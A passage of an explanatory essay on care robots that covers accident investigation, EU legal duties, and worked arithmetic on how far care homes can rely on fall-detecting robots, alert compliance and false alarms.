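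In June 2023 the project investigated an imaginary case of a girl whose attachment to a robot dog became stressful after a virus changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical reasons, the team staged only the investigation, not the harm. The investigators again found the cause using witnesses and the log.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented case. Paul, a warehouse worker, wears an exoskeleton, a powered frame on his arms, to lift boxes. He argues with Mike, his co-worker and supervisor, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on alone, against his manager's advice and without waiting for another supervisor. A box falls on his face, and he says afterwards that the exoskeleton had stopped responding.

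The manager said Paul had been upset and made a wrong movement. But every reading in the log had dropped to zero when Paul fell, which supported his account, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had disconnected it on purpose while he was not moving a box. Without the log, the investigators might have had only the manager's word against that of an injured man who had already broken the rules.

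Paul's decision to work unsupervised still mattered, and the investigators recommended making a manager's order to stop work compulsory. They also wanted a fail-safe to prevent a power failure from freezing the wearer's arms under a load. A care home could learn from both findings, because neither a breach of the rules nor a dangerous design excuses the other.

The log was less useful for settling the quarrel. Mike said Paul had pushed him, and Paul denied it. The recorder showed no arm movement at the time, but a fault had stopped it from capturing the sensors that read the wearer's muscles, so the investigators could not be confident about what happened. It also took only one reading a second, and a shove can be quicker than that. Winfield and colleagues treat missing data as a normal hazard of working with real machines. A hospital should expect the same and check that its recorders work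 before an accident happens.

### Who would investigate

When Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2020, Britain had no body responsible for investigating accidents like Rose's. A care home could report one to the care regulator, the CQC, or to the Health and Safety Executive, since the home is also a workplace. Winfield and colleagues doubted that either had the necessary expertise. Someone injured by a robot in her own home might have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill.

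The proposed team has an independent lead investigator, an independent expert on how people interact with robots, an independent expert on hardware and software, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and an engineer from the manufacturer. The manager and the engineer know things that the others need, but in Rose's case the manager would be judging their own organisation's cleaning rules and the engineer their own company's design. It might be better to question them as witnesses and leave the conclusions to the other three.

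Aviation accident investigators try to learn from an accident without assigning blame, and the rules restrict the use of their evidence against individuals. This encourages people to be honest. Michelle is more likely to mention the disinfectant if she doesn't expect to lose her job over it. But Winfield also describes the recorder as essential for establishing accountability, and an injured resident's lawyer would want its data. If staff learn that the robot's log can get them dismissed, they may talk less freely, or switch the robot off before doing anything they might have to explain. A care home would need to decide who can see the log, and for what purpose, before an accident.

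### Who answers in law

European rules on care robots place every duty on a person or an organisation, so a company cannot pass its duties to a robot it sells or uses.

ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, is aimed at manufacturers. The 2014 edition, as Winfield and colleagues summarise it, covers mobile servant robots, robots that assist people physically and robots that carry them. The hazards it addresses include wrong autonomous decisions and people being unaware of the robot. It does not cover medical robots, and it leaves ethical hazards to standards such as BS 8611. A draft revision widens the scope to service robots in general. Following the standard helps a manufacturer show that it took care, but does not shift responsibility for a dangerous design to the robot.

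The EU AI Act applies its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. A care robot is in that class if it counts as a medical device, or its AI is a safety component of one, and the medical-device rules also require an outside body to assess it. Having vulnerable users is not enough by itself. A robot sold to monitor patients' heart rate and breathing would normally qualify, but one that only fetches drinks and announces lunch probably would not. If a robot counts as machinery, its classification also depends partly on the EU's separate rules for machines.

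The Act also classes some uses as high-risk whatever the product, including recognising people's emotions from biometric data such as their faces. Ari could therefore count as high-risk, because its offer of a video call depends partly on reading the user's expression.

In 2026 the EU gave companies more time to prepare by postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

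Article 14 will then require providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or market it as their own, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, disregard its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, since the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot missed defects even though they thought they were checking carefully.

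Article 26 covers deployers, such as hospitals or care homes that use the system. They must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs they control for at least six months. With six months of logs, Rose's investigators might have been able to tell when the sensors began to fail. A hospital that assigns oversight to one nurse but gives her no time for it has arguably broken its duty to support her.

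Deciding what a human overseer should check is difficult. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* (2023) describes software that an English local authority used to predict which older people were at risk of falling. UK data-protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Some of the project team wanted a practitioner to review the case notes of everyone the software flagged. Others preferred to remove only ineligible people, such as those already in a care home. Both checks covered only people on the list, so neither would reveal that the software had wrongly left someone off, and that person would get no call.

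Article 26 also does little for families, because the Act does not count someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. A woman who buys a robot to watch her husband has no duty under the Act to train herself or keep logs. That is reasonable, but no one in the home then has those duties, so she depends on the provider to design the robot well and explain its limits.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after an injury. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person may be able to claim against the importer or another company in the supply chain. A court can order a company to disclose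 relevant evidence, which could include a robot's log, and will presume a defect if the company refuses.

A court judging whether a product is defective considers how the company presented it and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. A brochure that promises peace of mind while you are out could therefore count against a manufacturer whose robot stops detecting falls when it loses its internet connection. According to the directive's preamble, a product could be defective if it fails to stay safe when disconnected.

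If Rose lived in an EU country and had bought her robot under the new rules, she could not claim for the fall, because the robot did not cause it, but she could claim for any injury caused by lying on the floor longer than she would have with a working alarm. The disinfectant would not reduce what the manufacturer owed her, although the manufacturer might try to recover some of the money from the complex. A court can reduce compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm, so the manufacturer's lawyers would probably bring up the forgotten bracelet. Her lawyers could answer with the why-because analysis, which shows that the bracelet would not have worked.

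## How much monitoring to hand over: a worked example

A care-home manager who buys a robot for the night shift has to decide in advance how many of the staff's own rounds to keep. Simple arithmetic shows when the robot would make residents safer and when it would make them less safe. All the figures are invented except those credited to a source.

### A hundred falls and two watchers

Suppose that night staff check every bedroom at intervals and find 70 of every 100 falls before lying on the floor does the resident more harm. The home then adds a robot that goes from room to room with a camera. It detects 90 of every 100 falls, and staff answer all its alerts. Assume also that the misses are independent, meaning that the robot is no more likely to miss a fall that staff have missed than any other fall. The robot then misses one in ten of the 30 falls that staff miss, so only three in 100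 go unnoticed.

The manager may decide that such a good robot allows fewer rounds. If the staff cut back until their rounds catch only 20 falls, they miss 80, and the robot misses eight of those. That is more than the three missed with the original rounds and the robot together, but far fewer than the 30 missed with those rounds alone. The home could stop the rounds and miss only ten. If the robot really is this good, it is reasonable to hand over most of the monitoring for falls.

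The example counts falls that somebody finds in time, not falls or injuries prevented. Studies have not confirmed that fall detectors reduce either, according to the systematic review *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, and the same is true of bed alarms.

### The break-even point

The share of falls that everyone misses is the share the rounds miss multiplied by the share the robot misses. With the reduced rounds, residents are exactly as safe as they were without a robot when that product equals the original 30 per cent. If d is the share of falls the robot detects,

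0.8 × (1 − d) = 0.3, so d = 1 − 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.625

A robot that detects fewer than 62.5 per cent of falls therefore leaves these residents worse off than they would be without one. One that detects half would leave 40 falls in 100 unnoticed. The break-even point depends on how far the home cuts its rounds. It drops to 40 per cent if the rounds still catch half the falls, and rises to 70 per cent if the rounds stop. If the staff keep up their full rounds, even a poor robot helps a little, as long as its alerts don't take up too much of their time.

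Laboratory results suggest that a robot could easily exceed 62.5 per cent. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a review, lists prototypes with accuracies of 95 and 100 per cent, but on staged falls. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, tested a ceiling camera on real falls. It monitored seven residents of a Japanese care facility, all with Parkinson's disease or a related condition, for 22 to 63 days each. Two researchers confirmed 74 falls from the recordings, of which the system had detected 39, or 52.7 per cent. Engineers updated the software partway through, and it detected 23 of 34 falls, or 67.6 per cent, among the residents monitored afterwards.

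The overall figure is below the hypothetical break-even point, and the later figure is above it. The later figure's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 49.5 to 82.6 per cent, so a manager with these rounds couldn't tell from the study whether the camera was good enough to replace the rounds.

The same study also supports a less strict standard. Staff at the facility recorded 21 of the 74 falls, or 28.4 per cent. If a home's rounds catch the same share, a robot that detects 28.4 per cent of falls would make up for losing all of those rounds. The comparison is rough, because a resident who gets up unaided may not tell anyone, and staff may record falls they didn't find in time. But a home that has never measured how many falls its rounds catch can't know how good a robot needs to be.

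A robot on wheels is also limited by where it goes. *Robots in Nursing Homes* (Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein, 2025) describes a planned trial of a night patrol in three dementia units with 110 residents, using Temi, the same kind of robot that the Barcelona home tried. Temi would look into most rooms once or twice an hour, and the researchers want it to detect at least 95 per cent of falls. They also cite research in which 66 to 75 per cent of nursing-home falls happened in the resident's room. If a robot detected 95 per cent of those falls and none elsewhere, it would detect between 63 and 71 per cent of all falls, barely above the break-even point. The share of falls in bedrooms is probably higher at night. However, the 95 per cent figure is only a target so far, and Malinsky works for the company that is developing the system.

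### When alerts go unanswered

The calculation so far assumes that someone answers every alert. Suppose staff answer only 60 per cent. A robot that detects 90 per cent of falls then brings help to 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent, of them, and the other 46 per cent are effectively missed. The table gives the number of falls missed out of 100.

| | Staff answer every alert | Staff answer 60% of alerts |
|---|---|---|
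| No robot, full rounds | 30 | 30 |
| Robot, full rounds | 3 | 14 |
| Robot, reduced rounds | 8 | 37 |

A home that keeps its full rounds can ignore many alerts and still do better than it did without the robot. A home that cuts its rounds also does better if it answers the alerts. The danger comes from cutting rounds and ignoring alerts, because residents then lose the rounds without gaining the robot's help. In Meyer's terms, the staff show high reliance on silence and low compliance with alerts.

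Even if the robot detected every fall, staff who answered 60 per cent of alerts would miss 32 falls in 100, still more than they would miss without the robot. With the original sensor, they would need to answer at least 69 per cent of alerts to do as well as they would without it.

The combination could easily arise in a care home, because different people make the two decisions. A manager who plans shifts around the robot, as Japan's staffing rules allow, has decided to trust that no alert means no one needs help. The night worker decides whether to answer each alert. The manager may have seen the sensor's detection rate but not how often staff respond. The worker knows how many alerts she ignores but may not know that the staffing plan assumes she answers them all.

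### Why most alerts are false

Ignoring alerts can be understandable when few of them are real. Suppose a resident is on the floor in one check out of 1,000, and the robot detects 90 per cent of falls but also raises a false alert in 2 per cent of the checks where nobody has fallen. In 100,000 checks, it would detect 90 of the 100 falls and raise 1,998 false alerts. Only 90 of its 2,088 alerts, or about one in 23, would be real.

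In a home where the robot checks 20 residents ten times a night, 100,000 checks take 500 nights. Staff would get about four false alerts a night and a real one every five or six nights. Even if the sensor caught every real event, the same rate of false alerts would mean that only about 5 per cent of alerts were real, because nearly all the checks are of people who are safely in bed. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low rate of false alerts is usually wrong when it sounds.

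The camera that Kamo and colleagues tested did much better, with 45.3 per cent of its alerts real. But the residents it monitored fell at a rate of about 100 times a year each, whereas Malinsky and colleagues cite an average of 1.7 for nursing homes. If the camera gave false alerts just as often in an average nursing home, only about one alert in 70 would be real. That could be too pessimistic, because people who seldom fall may also set off fewer false alerts. The estimate is still in line with the hospital studies mentioned in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, in which 80 to 99 per cent of alarms were false or clinically insignificant.

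Alerts about frequent events are much easier to get right. *A Night-Time Monitoring System (eNightLog) to Prevent Elderly Wandering in Hostels* reports three false alarms, compared with 2,762 times that residents left their beds. Staff would soon learn to trust such a system, but most of its alerts would be about people going to the toilet.

Counting only staff time, answering every alert is worthwhile even if only one in 23 is real. At two minutes a visit, staff would spend about 46 minutes for each fall they found. But a worker holding someone up in the shower can't leave to check an alert that is probably false, and four interruptions a night could bring the robot close to Menon and Holthaus's disengagement threshold.

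Studies disagree on how much false alerts reduce compliance. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites studies in which false alerts made people slower and less likely to respond. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes mixed results from driving simulators, where some drivers complied about equally often at different rates of false alarm. In that paper's second experiment, people ignored fairly reliable warnings as well as less reliable ones. The drop to 60 per cent in the example is therefore an assumption, and a home would have to measure its own figure.

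A less sensitive alarm can bring help to more patients, though designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest sign of trouble so that they miss as little as possible. Suppose that a stricter setting cuts the robot's false alerts from 2 per cent of checks to 0.2 per cent, but also cuts its detection rate from 90 to 75 per cent. Now 27 per cent of its alerts are real. If staff therefore answer 90 per cent of them, the robot brings help to 67.5 per cent of those who fall, up from 54 per cent. With reduced rounds, the home misses 26 falls in 100 instead of 37, which makes the arrangement slightly useful rather than harmful.

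### The closed bathroom door

The most doubtful assumption in the example so far is that the robot and the staff miss falls independently. Suppose instead that all ten falls the robot misses happen behind closed bathroom doors, where a night worker glancing in from the corridor can't see them either. The home then misses ten falls in 100 whether it keeps its full rounds or cuts them, because the staff find only falls that the robot has already found.

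But on a short round, where the staff look can matter more than how many falls they find. If they skipped most of the bedrooms and checked every bathroom, they might find only 20 falls in 100, but these would include the ten that the robot misses, so the staff and the robot together would miss none.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, gave a well-known warning about adding watchers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards on nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, sets out and tests in a computer simulation:

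- In a common-mode error, one fault defeats all the safeguards together. A second aircraft engine is useful if the first one stops, but it is also one more engine that could catch fire and bring down the plane.
- Social shirking is Sagan's name for diffusion of responsibility.
- Overcompensation means taking more risks because the system seems safer.

All three problems could occur on the night shift. The closed door is a common-mode error, a worker who looks less carefully because the robot has just been round is shirking, and a manager who cuts the rounds may be overcompensating. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. He adds a fourth problem: dedicated workers bypass a safety measure because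 it stops them doing their job. On a night shift, someone might mute the robot's alerts to finish washing a resident.

Sagan's argument is a warning rather than a finding. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that nobody had public data on how strong these effects are, and that the result depends heavily on the assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each new colleague lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each new colleague instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force never becomes completely useless. On these figures, two guards together are 84 per cent effective in Sagan's version and 87 per cent in the other, so both versions favour adding a second guard. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought that an earlier article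 had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy.

The care-home example makes an even stronger case for a second watcher, because a robot doesn't become less vigilant when others are watching too. If it detects 90 per cent of falls and staff answer its alerts, residents would be better off than before even if staff stopped looking altogether. The robot does harm only if something else also goes wrong. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation gave a similar result for overcompensation, which did not make the system backfire by itself but left it vulnerable to a common-mode error. In the care-home example, cutting the rounds means that five more falls in 100 go undetected while the robot works, and 50 more on a night when it fails. The simulation can't confirm that real homes behave like this, since its results follow from its own assumptions and much of its common-mode error comes from terrorists joining the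 guards.

### Keeping the rounds useful

In the worst case in the table, 37 of every 100 falls are missed. A perfect sensor would reduce that only to 32, whereas getting staff to answer 90 per cent of alerts would reduce it to 15, and restoring the full rounds would reduce it to 14. Changing what staff do would therefore reduce missed falls more than a better camera would.

A written division of duties and a minimum number of rounds both help keep the share of falls that staff catch from dropping. Without them, staff can gradually make fewer rounds even if no one decided on the change. *Nocturnal digital surveillance in aged populations*, a systematic review, notes that some night-time systems replace scheduled visits. In *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes*, night staff said they used cameras to decide which residents they could leave undisturbed.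 They thought this gave residents calmer nights, but that cameras could not replace human care. A written rule could preserve that benefit for residents who sleep badly and name those whom staff must still visit in person.

No trial seems to have tested whether such a document, or a fixed number of retained rounds, reduces missed falls. Keeping the rounds may not be enough, because staff could look without noticing, as the Berlin students did. It would probably help if each round included a task the robot can't do, such as opening the bathroom door. The document should also specify who takes over while the robot charges. The robot in Malinsky and colleagues' plan runs for eight hours on a battery, which may not cover both the evening and night shifts.

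### Making a failure visible

A light or message that shows when the robot isn't watching, and an alarm that sounds when it loses its connection, would stop people from assuming a patient is safe because the robot hasn't sent an alert. If the robot is offline for one hour in ten and nobody knows, a home with reduced rounds misses about 15 falls in 100, even if staff answer every alert. If an alarm alerts the staff, and enough of them are on duty to go back to full rounds until someone repairs the connection, they miss about 10 in 100.

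No study appears to have tested such an alarm with care staff. Kamo and colleagues come closest to showing how often it would sound. They excluded 152 of 6,424 recorded hours (2.4 per cent) because of malfunctions or because someone was entering or leaving the room, but a home can't exclude those hours. If the robot were offline for that long, the alarm would save only about one fall in 100 over the year, but nearly all the benefit would come during the outages, when residents have the least protection.

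There is less reason to expect a visible sign to help much. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, some people in the evacuation experiment followed the robot even after a member of staff had apologised and told them it was broken. In *A case study in designing trustworthy interactions*, Zhong, Fraile and colleagues (2023) showed women with children a video of a robot that screened for depression around childbirth. The women found the robot clearer and more persuasive when it explained more about its data and decisions, but their understanding of how it decided remained low. In the medicine experiment, explanations did not clearly change people's choices. None of these studies tested a plain "not watching" light, which is easier to understand than an explanation. But a worker at the other end of the corridor wouldn't see the light, so the warning also has to reach the device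 she uses for alerts.

### Getting alerts answered

Test alarms would show how many alerts staff answer and might remind them to answer more. A manager could put a weighted dummy on the floor of an empty bedroom and time how long someone takes to come, which would test the robot and the staff together.

No trial seems to have shown that test alarms make care staff answer more real ones. The nearest evidence comes from American nuclear sites, where mock attackers try to break in. Bunn says these exercises have been very useful for finding weaknesses, but the guards know when a test is happening, and he expects them to be less likely to shirk then. A care home could avoid this problem by not announcing when tests will happen, although each test would take a worker away from residents, and too many would amount to more false alerts. A few tests also wouldn't measure the response rate precisely.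 If staff answered 12 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent, so the home couldn't tell whether they reach the 69 per cent needed to break even.

Two other measures are meant to make answering alerts easier or more worthwhile. In Malinsky and colleagues' plan, a worker who gets an alert can look through Temi's camera and speak to the resident before deciding whether to go, so a false alert would take her a few seconds instead of a walk. They also aim for no more than 10 per cent of alerts to be false, including alerts about residents who are only trying to get up. For falls alone, at one fall per 1,000 checks, that would allow roughly one false alert in 9,500 checks, a rate about 190 times lower than that of the robot in the example.

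*Enhancing Patient Safety Through an Integrated Internet of Things Patient Care System* describes a hospital mattress that signals when a patient sits up, moves to the edge of the bed or gets out. For each patient, staff can choose whether to receive the early signals. Falls were less common with the system, and earlier signals may have given nurses more time to arrive. The study was not randomized, so something else could have caused the difference.

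### Training on real failures

Training that shows staff what the robot misses can make them rely less on its silence as a sign that all is well. *Check the box!* cites earlier research in which people who had met a system's errors in training checked its output more often afterwards. This evidence is stronger than that for most of the other measures, but it doesn't come from care homes. The effect may also fade, as it largely did within a week in the experiment with the imaginary cat.

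In an online simulation described in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), 16 people repeatedly chose whether to let a hospital robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it by hand. On its own, the robot succeeded three times in four. A success earned 50 points and a failure lost 100, so letting it work alone earned 12.5 points on average, while steering it always earned 30. Yet the researchers estimate from their model that people who trusted the robot let it work alone at least 91 per cent of the time. Steering took more effort, which may partly explain this.

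The probability that a trusting person kept trusting the robot after a failure ranged from 0.67, when the robot apologised and promised to do better, to 0.88, when it denied being at fault. After each success, someone who had stopped trusting the robot had a 0.21 chance of trusting it again. At that rate, ten successes in a row would restore trust in about nine in ten of these people. A monitoring robot could have ten uneventful checks in a single night, and staff would probably count them as successes.

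One training session when the robot arrives is therefore unlikely to be enough. A home could repeat the training every few months using failures from its own records, such as the night the connection dropped or the fall behind the bathroom door. It would have to guess the interval, because there seem to be no studies of how long the effect lasts in care staff.
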